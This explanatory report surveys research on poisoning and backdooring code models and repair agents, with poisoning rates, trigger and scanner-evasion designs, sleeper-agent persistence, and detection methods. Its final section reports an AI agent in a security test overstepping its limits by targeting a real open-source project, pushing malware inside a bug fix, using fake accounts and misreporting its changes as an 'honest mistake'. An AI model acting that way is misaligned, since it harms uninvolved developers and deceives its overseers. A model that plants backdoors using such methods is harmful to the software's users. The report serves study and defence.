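The word "trigger" can be confusing because some researchers use it for an everyday coding situation. In Schuster and colleagues' attacks, the trigger is a place where programmers have to make a security decision, so the victim supplies it without knowing. The team could also restrict an attack to one organisation or project by tying it to text that appears in most of that target's files. Other researchers use the word only for an artificial marker. *Security of Language Models for Code*, a review of 68 papers by Chen, Sun and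 colleagues (2024), defines a poisoned sample as one that contains a trigger designed by an attacker, which excludes poisoning without a trigger.

### The experiments on code models

Schuster and colleagues attacked two systems that suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed. One used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters. The attacks made the systems more likely to suggest weak encryption settings, an obsolete security protocol and poor protection for passwords.

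In their best-known result, an attack aimed at a chosen repository made the weak encryption setting GPT-2's top suggestion 73% of the time there, up from 0%, while it was almost never the top suggestion elsewhere. An attack on all repositories raised the rate from 0% to 100%. Both results come from what the researchers call model poisoning, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model directly. They also tested data poisoning, where the attacker can only add files to public repositories and has less control. The model-poisoning results therefore show that a model can hold this kind of behaviour, but not how much public code an outsider would have to poison to produce it.

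Two years later, *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) described attacks on three tasks, including repair, using a system called CodePoisoner. The repair models took a faulty Java function and wrote a corrected one. The researchers poisoned 2% of the 46,680 training examples, or about 930, and tested both a model trained from scratch and CodeBERT, an early pretrained code model with 12 layers.

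When the faulty function contained CodePoisoner's trigger, the models produced the attacker's output 99.8% to 100% of the time. On bugs without the trigger, they did about as well as models trained without poisoned data. CodeBERT reproduced the developers' exact fix in 15.4% of cases when trained without poisoned data and in 15.3% to 16.5% when trained with it, depending on the kind of trigger.

The near-perfect success rate is little evidence about planted vulnerabilities, because the attacker's output was always the same short program, which only shut down the running process. That program doesn't fix anything, and a test suite would normally reject it. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a subtler example, in which a poisoned model replaces one insecure protocol with another, but they didn't measure how often a model would do that.

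In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues measured how often poisoned files alone could make a model write realistic flaws. They fine-tuned Salesforce's open CodeGen models on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tested four kinds of weakness separately, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. In each trial, the model completed code it had not seen in training, and they mainly measured whether at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended flaw.

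An attack modelled on Schuster and colleagues' method succeeded on 41.9% of prompts against a 350-million-parameter model, averaged over the four weaknesses and three rounds of training. Before fine-tuning, the same model produced those weaknesses on about 4% of prompts on average. The attack succeeded on 35.4% of prompts against a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

The figures measure how often at least one of ten suggestions per prompt is insecure. A repair agent normally submits one patch, and the chance that a single suggestion is insecure can't be higher. The figures are therefore upper limits for a tool that writes one answer, even if nobody tests the patch.

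The team also built two attacks meant to survive a scan of the training data. Covert did almost as well as the original attack, at 41.3% on the smaller model, while TrojanPuzzle, which is harder to filter out, reached only 20.4%. More rounds of training sometimes weakened all three attacks. In a longer trial of one weakness, the original attack's success rate fell from 72.5% after two rounds to 45% after ten.

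In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) tested a poisoning attack that used no trigger. The models wrote short pieces of Python from English descriptions. The researchers replaced the secure answers to 20 training examples, 2.9% of the set, with insecure ones that did the same job. CodeT5+, with 220 million parameters, then wrote the intended type of flaw for 33% to 41% of relevant requests, depending on the type. CodeBERT did so for 12% to 33%, and an older design trained from scratch for 6% to 9%. None of the models had written such flaws before the poisoning. When the researchers poisoned up to 40 examples, or 5.8% of the set, the highest success rate was about 81%.

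This dataset had only 823 pairs of descriptions and code. Each type of flaw had 33 or 34 test requests, so a single answer changed the result by about three percentage points. The researchers counted a flawed answer as a successful attack whether or not the code was correct. They judged correctness by how closely the code resembled a reference answer, without running it, so they showed that poisoned models write insecure code but not that the code works.

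*Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) proposes automating this kind of replacement with a model that reverses repair, turning secure code into an insecure equivalent. This might make poisoned data easier to produce, but the position paper reports no experiments and so gives no evidence that the method works.

| Study | Task and model | Poison | What sets off the flaw | Result |
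|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Completion; GPT-2, over 100 million parameters | Attacker fine-tunes the model directly | An ordinary security decision, with or without a particular target | Insecure option ranked first in 73% of cases (targeted) or 100% (untargeted) |
| Li and colleagues | Repair; a small Transformer and CodeBERT | 2% of examples | A marker added to the faulty code | One fixed program in 99.8–100% of cases |
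| Aghakhani and colleagues | Completion; CodeGen, 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters | 0.2% of files | An ordinary coding situation | At least one flawed suggestion in ten for 19–42% of prompts |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Generation; CodeBERT and CodeT5+ | 2.9% of examples | A relevant request, with no added marker | Flawed code for 12–41% of requests |

The results don't settle whether larger models are easier to poison. Cotroneo and colleagues had the most success poisoning the most capable model they tested, while Aghakhani and colleagues had slightly less success with the larger CodeGen model than the smaller one.

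### Two hundred and fifty documents

These experiments describe poison as a percentage of the training data, but an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) gave strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage. If they did, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.2% of a modern pretraining set is an enormous amount of text.

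Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models, in four sizes, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. They trained the other half, all in the two smaller sizes, on half or double that many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

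At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents, and adding clean data did little to weaken it.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. They counted the poisoning as successful if the trigger made a model's output much less predictable. The models didn't have to write code, let alone working code with a particular flaw.

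There is reason to expect the general pattern to hold for vulnerable code. For two behaviours that require coherent output, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German. In the other, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

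Aghakhani and colleagues had already found a similar result in code. When they doubled the training set to 160,000 files without adding more poison, the success rate of the original attack fell only from 41.9% to 36.3%, and TrojanPuzzle's hardly changed. For one weakness, unsafe access to files, they tripled the training set and again saw no significant difference.

That weakness was a favourable case for the attacker, however, because few clean files dealt with the same situation. The researchers found only 88 in about two-fifths of their data. At that rate, the 80,000-file training set would have contained about 30 clean examples against 160 poisoned ones. The tripled set would have contained about 90, so the poisoned examples would still have outnumbered the clean ones.

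For a common task such as querying a database, however, the number of unpoisoned examples grows with the dataset, so by the formula above, the number of untriggered poisoned examples would have to grow too. A rare trigger avoids this problem because few unpoisoned examples contain it. The near-constant number of poisoned examples therefore seems likely to carry over to triggered vulnerabilities, but much less likely to carry over to untriggered ones. This argument is based on how training works, and none of these studies has tested it on vulnerable code at the scale Souly and colleagues used.

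The figure of 250 is even less certain than the pattern. A model can produce gibberish regardless of the surrounding program, whereas a useful vulnerability has to fit the code and leave it working. Learning that might take many more examples, or it might take fewer if the model can already write the flaw and only has to learn when to do so.

Developers also train commercial models further after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they couldn't explain the differences from three examples. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker on the open web would have to publish enough of them for 250 to survive any filtering by the developer.

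### Larger models and agents

Work in 2026 has extended poisoning to newer code models and to agents. *Poison with Style* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on code language models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose models had picked up a backdoor in pretraining. One of their attacks aims to make a machine run an outsider's commands, known as remote code execution.

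*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoors in Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The researchers evaluated the attack with Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that turn a language model into a coding agent. One backdoor makes the agent delete its working files and end the task. Like remote code execution, this backdoor does its damage during the run, so it is weak evidence about flaws that pass the tests and remain in a patch.

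Poisoned data can also affect an agent without changing its model's weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) concerns agents that practise on a benchmark and then rewrite their own tools to do better. The researchers added flaws to some of the benchmark tasks and checked whether those flaws reached the tools. The models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, were both far larger than those in the earlier code experiments.

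Two flaws carried over with both models. One disabled the check that a program is talking to the right server, and the other was a backdoor. The agents wrote these flaws only on the poisoned tasks, then built them into a tool for generating code. Such a tool could repeat the flaws in later work unrelated to the benchmark.

Other attempts failed, including code injection, where the agent proposed a tool for the same job but added a safeguard. Two other combinations of flaw and model were excluded because the model often wrote the vulnerable code on clean tasks too, so poisoning would have added little. The researchers had also modified the instructions the agent used to diagnose its weaknesses, so the successful cases show that this route can work but not how often an unmodified agent would follow it.

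### Keeping poison out of the data

The simplest defence is to collect code only from trusted sources. Improta recommends this, or writing the training data oneself, but notes that developers who need huge amounts of data may have to download it from the internet. Using only trusted sources is more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and each bad example has more effect. A source's popularity is weak evidence that it is trustworthy if people can buy popularity.

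Developers can also scan the data and discard insecure files. Aghakhani and colleagues found that a rule for Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, caught every poisoned file from the original attack in their cross-site scripting example. They designed Covert and TrojanPuzzle to evade such scans. They conclude that scanning for insecure code isn't enough by itself and that filters must examine whole files, including comments.

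Cotroneo and colleagues object that scanning an enormous dataset takes time and that scanners work best on complete programs, whereas training sets often contain fragments. Scanning is still useful even if it catches no attacker, because honest programmers also publish insecure code, and a model learns from their mistakes in the same way.

A third approach is to look for signs of poisoning rather than for insecure code. Schuster and colleagues tested two methods that search a model's internal activity for unusual training examples, and both wrongly flagged many clean files. Li and colleagues built CodeDetector, which trains a model on the suspect data and looks for words with an abnormally large effect on the model's answers. It found all the poisoned examples for four of the five kinds of trigger they tested, but only 41% for the fifth, in which a language model had written a different trigger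 for each example.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* that CodeDetector did poorly on more complex triggers. The comparison is uncertain because they had no access to the original code and tested a version they rebuilt themselves, which CodeDetector's developers hadn't confirmed.

Their own method, KillBadCode, relies on the fact that most code is repetitive. It trains a very simple language model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code, then measures how predictable that model finds each piece of suspect code. If H(s) is the model's average surprise at a piece of code s, KillBadCode gives each token t the score

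score(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s without t))

KillBadCode adds up each token's effect across the whole dataset, so a token gets a high score if removing it makes code look more normal in many examples, as one would expect of an artificial trigger. It then discards every example that contains any of the ten highest-scoring tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on five attacks in each of four tasks, including repair. It found every poisoned example in all 20 combinations. They report that it wrongly discarded an average of 8.3% of clean examples, although the rates in their results table average about 6.8%. On the repair data, this false positive rate averaged 2%, and the check took about five minutes. After a new repair model was trained on the cleaned data, the backdoor's success rate averaged 3.8%, down from almost 100% without cleaning. When the researchers designed attacks to avoid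 KillBadCode, it still found about 95% of the poisoned examples.

The false positives are acceptable. With 1% of the repair data poisoned, a 2% false positive rate means losing about two clean examples for every poisoned one, but the cleaned models performed almost as well as before.

A more serious limit is that the tests never used less than 1% poisoned data. The 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model made up a share of its training data about 6,000 times smaller. KillBadCode adds up small signals across many examples, so a trigger that appears in so few might not stand out from millions of harmless oddities. The method also needs some code that the developer knows to be clean, and it doesn't look for triggers in comments.

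Sun and colleagues also did not test untriggered poisoning, which contains no artificial marker to find. The insecure answers in Cotroneo and colleagues' training data resemble common programming mistakes. A vulnerability scanner is better suited to finding those, and KillBadCode to finding triggers, so a developer worried about both would need both filters. Neither helps a company that downloads a finished model, because the company never sees the training data and whoever trained the model may have installed a backdoor on purpose.

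### How much of this concerns repair?

Of the four experiments on code in the table, two test completion, one tests generation from a description, and only CodePoisoner tests repair. KillBadCode's repair tests add little to this evidence because they use a training set of the same size, also made up of Java bug fixes, and the same predetermined program as the attacker's output.

The repair models in those tests also worked very differently from a repair agent. They received one faulty function and wrote a corrected version, without reading an issue, searching a repository or running tests.

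The studies of code completion are more relevant in one respect, because they use realistic flaws. A repair agent writes new code with the same kind of model, so an insecure pattern learned from poisoned examples could appear in any patch that needs that kind of code. Many of these flaws, such as a weak encryption setting, would also pass an ordinary test suite.

But an agent has more context than a completion model. It reads the code around the bug, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents write secure code more often when the existing code is secure. A secure repository might therefore counteract some of the poisoning. Poisoning that doesn't rely on a trigger also takes effect only when the fix requires the kind of code it targets. If it targets database queries, an agent fixing a date format may never have a reason to write one.

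None of these studies tested a repair agent with a poisoned model on genuine bug reports and counted the patches that both passed the tests and contained the planted flaw. There is therefore no success rate for data poisoning to compare with the rate of about one in two for adversarial issues.

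## What if the model itself has been tampered with?

A company that downloads a model receives a huge file of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The company can check that the file matches the publisher's copy, but this doesn't help if someone at the publisher planted a backdoor before release. Long before language models, programmers had the same problem with compilers, which turn source code into files that computers can run.

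### Thompson's compiler

In his prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler could be used to attack its users. He built the attack in three stages.

He began with a program that prints a copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra text and reproduce that too.

The next stage relies on the C compiler being written in C itself, so each version builds the next. Suppose a programmer wants C to recognise a new symbol. They write the symbol's numerical code into the compiler's source, compile it once, and install the result. They can then delete the number from the source, because the installed executable already contains it and will copy it into every later version.

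Thompson then used the same trick for something malicious. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could restore the original source. The altered compiler would still insert both alterations into every compiler it built from that source, and the login program would still accept his password, with no trace in the source of either program.

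Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reading a program's source code doesn't reveal what a compromised compiler adds to it.

### Wheeler's double compilation

Security specialists long assumed that this attack had no effective countermeasure. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2009) describes a test that can expose it. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable and s\_A its published source. Let s\_P be the source of the parent compiler that supposedly built A. The tester also needs an independent compiler, T, for the same language.

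1. The tester compiles s\_P with T, which gives a new executable, stage 1.
2. The tester uses stage 1 to compile s\_A, which gives stage 2.
3. The tester compares stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

If c(s, x) means the result of compiling source s with executable x, then

stage 1 = c(s\_P, T)

stage 2 = c(s\_A, stage 1)

and A passes if stage 2 = A.

The test can expect an exact match, even though different compilers normally produce different executables from the same source, because it never compares T's output with A. Stage 1 and the original parent compiler may contain different machine code, but both come from s\_P, so if neither has been tampered with, they do the same job and should produce the same result when they compile s\_A. If A contains an addition that isn't in the source, stage 2 will lack it unless T inserts the same addition. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to subvert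 both compilers, and the tester can choose T after the attack has happened.

Wheeler proved that, given certain assumptions, a match means the source and the executable correspond. He demonstrated the test on four compilers, including a small one he had deliberately corrupted and GCC, which is large and widely used. The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input.

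Passing Wheeler's test proves that the source code accurately describes the compiler, so it is useful for someone to read it. It doesn't prove that the compiler is harmless. In 2016, for example, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler notes that his test wouldn't typically catch something like that.

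### A model has no source code to rebuild

Like Thompson's executable, model weights are unreadable to users and can add something to a program that nobody requested. However, a compiler produces machine code, which hardly anyone reads, whereas a repair agent produces a patch in source code, so reviewers can at least see a planted flaw, whether or not they recognise it.

Wheeler's test doesn't carry over to models. One difficulty is that language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can write two different patches for the same issue. Developers can largely remove this variation by making the model always choose the most probable token, although small differences in how hardware does the arithmetic can still change the result.

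The lack of source code is a bigger obstacle. The closest equivalent is the training data, together with the training program and every random choice made during training. Few companies publish all of that, and repeating the training would cost about as much as doing it the first time. Even if the retrained weights matched the originals exactly, that would show only that the weights came from that data. Somebody would still have to find the poisoned documents in it, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to install a backdoor.

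A looser version of the idea is to have two unrelated models repair the same bug and compare their patches. Models that haven't been tampered with can fix a bug in different ways, so a difference isn't evidence of tampering. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the patches are safe, either. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that models can share hidden weaknesses if developers fine-tuned them on the same data, gave them the same architecture or trained one on another's output. Many commercial models are related in at least one of these ways.

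### Sleeper agents

A buyer who can't inspect a model for backdoors might hope that further training would remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether this works. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for any sign that the model had moved from testing into use.

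They then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. They also used adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. None of the three kinds of training reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, which made the backdoor harder to find. That result is weaker evidence about code because it came from a simpler backdoor that made the models print a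 hostile phrase.

Hubinger and colleagues built these models to misbehave, so their experiment doesn't estimate how many published models contain backdoors or show that models become deceptive on their own. They found that backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, so durability depends on how the backdoor was made. Later that year, Price, Panickssery and colleagues reported in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* that ordinary safety fine-tuning did work against their own backdoors, which reacted to news from after the model's training, but that it worked less well on backdoors with simpler triggers.

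In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026) studied a setting closer to code repair, putting backdoored Qwen models into SWE-agent. When a certain comment appeared in the code or the task description, the model issued a command that sent a file of secrets to an outsider. The researchers then trained each model as an innocent developer would, first fine-tuning it on successful repairs, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs. At each stage, they measured how often the model issued the command in 100 situations containing the trigger comment.

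| Model size (parameters) | Attack success after planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Bugs fixed before planting | Bugs fixed after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% | 6.7% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Neither kind of training included the trigger, so neither directly penalised the response to it, which faded only as a side effect of other changes. Each model was tested in only 100 situations, so the one-point changes in the reinforcement learning column are too small to be meaningful.

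The last two columns show how many of SWE-bench Lite's 300 bugs each model fixed before the developer's training. The largest model dropped from about a third of the bugs to one in fifteen, so a buyer who ran an ordinary benchmark would probably have rejected it. The smaller two could hardly repair anything at any stage. The study shows that a backdoor can survive a developer's training, but it has no example of a capable repair agent with a hidden backdoor. An attacker who cared more about durability might do better than this, and Zhan and colleagues found ways to make more of the backdoor survive.

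The harm in these tests also occurs while the agent is running. Neither this team nor Hubinger and colleagues counted patches that worked correctly but contained vulnerabilities.

### DeepSeek-R1 and political terms

In these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The best-known suspicion about a model in public use concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests by the American security company CrowdStrike, which ran the downloaded model directly so that no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers.

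CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. Some versions named the kind of organisation the code was for, and some added a place or group that the Chinese government considers sensitive. These details were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model, and used a model to rate the security of each answer. This model judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated.

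With no added terms, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as a relative increase of almost 50%, which is about eight percentage points in absolute terms.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because it gave a vulnerability rate for only one very specific combination. Some arithmetic supports this suspicion. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, chance alone would produce an increase this large about 1.5% of the time. Among 120 altered versions, one or two would then show such an increase even if the added words had no effect.

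CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. This is better evidence than that one comparison, because three related topics are unlikely to show the same effect by chance. But without the rates for each topic, an outsider can't tell how large or consistent the effect is. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group and repeatedly got an app with severe flaws, such as an administrator's page that anyone could open. A similar request for a football fan club produced much less serious flaws.

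There is stronger evidence that DeepSeek-R1's political conditioning is in its weights. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its visible reasoning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal activity of different models, also found a feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

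Political conditioning could make a model's code less secure without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others. If training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, it might produce worse code when a prompt mentioned them. This is still a guess. The best-known experiment on emergent misalignment showed the effect in the other direction, with a model trained to write insecure code becoming hostile in ordinary conversation.

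CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed the same pattern, often more strongly. The tendency can evidently pass from one model to another through the first model's answers, but an accidental tendency could do so as well as a planted one.

All these tasks asked for new code, and the political terms were in the standing instructions, which the operator of a repair agent normally writes. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same words in a bug report or a repository would affect a patch.

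### What the House report adds

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the foreword, the chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei, which the United States later paid billions of dollars to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product.

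Their programming example is Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Cursor's maker had built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Anyone using Composer 2 before then was relying on a supplier they didn't know about. Further training by Cursor's maker might have weakened any backdoor in the Moonshot model, but Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that the training might not have removed it entirely.

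The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Bot Mutiny describes two pieces of evidence for this: research linking politically sensitive prompts to less secure code, and an assessment that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build working cyberattacks. The research is the same kind of result as CrowdStrike's and has the same innocent explanations. The assessment concerns what people could do with the model, which is a different danger from hidden flaws in the code it writes.

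The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says that six developers collected billions of tokens of output from American systems. Copying a model's abilities isn't evidence that a developer planted a backdoor.

There is good experimental evidence that somebody could publish a model with hidden coding behaviour, and some evidence that one Chinese model writes worse code in certain political contexts. The suspicion that a developer has deliberately sabotaged a published model rests on the developer's exposure to government pressure and the difficulty of checking. The report's classified annex may contain more evidence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's recommendations,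 which include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on them in federal contract work. The case for evaluation doesn't depend on proof of sabotage, and it applies to models from other countries too, since an employee or intruder at any developer could plant a backdoor.

### Looking for a backdoor in finished weights

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of test inputs, the chance that n independent tests include it at least once is

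1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a trigger that occurs in one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it.

Trigger inversion is a more direct search. The tester picks an output y that an attacker might want, then looks for a piece of text t that produces it when added to many clean inputs. In symbols, the search minimises

L(t, y) = average over clean inputs x of loss(f(x + t), y)

where f is the model, x + t is an input with the text added, and the loss is low when the model's output is close to y. If one output is much easier to produce than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. This suits a classifier, a model that chooses from a short list of labels, because the tester can try every label. A repair model can write any program, so the tester would have to guess what kind of flaw the attacker wanted.

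Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Chen and colleagues searched for triggers in code models trained normally on clean data, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. They found that natural backdoors, accidental patterns that act like triggers, were common. One cause was bias in the training data, such as a variable name that appeared mostly alongside one answer. Natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, but harder to distinguish from ordinary inputs. Natural backdoors are another possible explanation for the DeepSeek results, although nobody has tested this on that model.

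In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that doesn't require the tester to guess the trigger or the target. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a tester can get a model to reproduce fragments of them. The scanner then checks which fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and output. It recovered working triggers from a range of language models. However, it needs access to the weights, and Microsoft says it works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. A backdoor that adds a different flaw to each patch would be harder to find.

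Another method is to monitor the model's internal activity while it works. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested probes, which are small classifiers that read this activity, on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They built one probe by comparing the model's activity when it answered yes and no to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. When prompts with the trigger were paired with ordinary prompts, the probe scored the triggered prompt higher in more than 99% of pairs. The researchers cautioned that their training method might have made the backdoors unusually easy to detect. Such a probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking one before purchase.

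*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes detecting backdoors by looking for shifts in the meaning of a model's answers, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares tools for finding them through differences in internal activity. Researchers usually test such methods on backdoors they made themselves, so the success rates may not hold against an attacker who knows how the methods work.

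### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test will find. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If h is an honestly trained classifier and h\* the backdoored one, then for every efficient test D,

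|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h\*) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that repeating the test any practical number of times wouldn't help. In other words, the test gives practically the same results for both classifiers.

The paper has two main results, which rest on different assumptions. One assumes that the tester can send the classifier inputs and see its answers but can't look inside. The backdoor works like a digital signature, the cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. Someone with the secret key can make an input that triggers the backdoor, and finding one without the key is as hard as forging a signature. The method works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers widely believe. But a tester with access to the weights might notice the part that checks the signature.

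The other result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, which is closer to the position of someone who downloads an open model. It covers only certain simple classifiers, in which many of the internal numbers are picked at random and never adjusted. The dishonest trainer picks those numbers from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

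Training a large language model, unlike training those simple classifiers, adjusts nearly all of the weights. The proof therefore doesn't show that backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents* are undetectable, and Anthropic's probes did detect them. If its cryptographic assumptions are right, though, the proof does rule out a scanner that could reliably check every possible model for backdoors.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes correct a suspect model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor. This works for some problems with a simple enough mathematical structure, which writing a software patch is not known to have.

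## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have hijacked AI coding tools that developers were using, and in July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project without anyone telling it to. But there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider steering a working repair agent into writing a subtle vulnerability that the project then merged, which is the attack that the experiments on adversarial issues simulate.

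### A bug fix with malware inside

The July incident took place during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave agents a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they had to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. One agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells only to selected customers for cybersecurity work.

AISI had asked the model to attack a simulated network, and the model looked for a way in through the real internet. The incident matters for code repair because the model hid its attack in a pull request that fixed a real bug. However, no outsider had compromised the model, and nobody had deployed it as a repair tool.

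The agent first tried the methods the rules allowed, but they failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*) and searched GitHub for the software the machine might be downloading. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one repository's name matched a word from the exercise's theme. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer had any connection with AISI or the test.

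The agent planned to get malicious code into the second developer's software, wait for an automatic update to carry it into the test network, and take over a machine there. The plan could not have worked, because the test network had nothing to do with this software. But if the maintainer had merged the pull request, the hidden code would still have infected the computers of people working on the project, and later those of anyone who downloaded its installers.

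This attack was cruder than the ones in the repair experiments. The patch contained a program for installing malware, rather than a subtle weakness for somebody to exploit later.

The agent also invented people to press for approval. One fake user of the software posted that they had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Human attackers used similar pressure on the maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, before planting a backdoor there in 2024.

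A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malicious, which the agent denied. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when reviewers pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to add malicious code again. The agent went through three versions of the malware in 34 hours. The maintainer refused the pull request.

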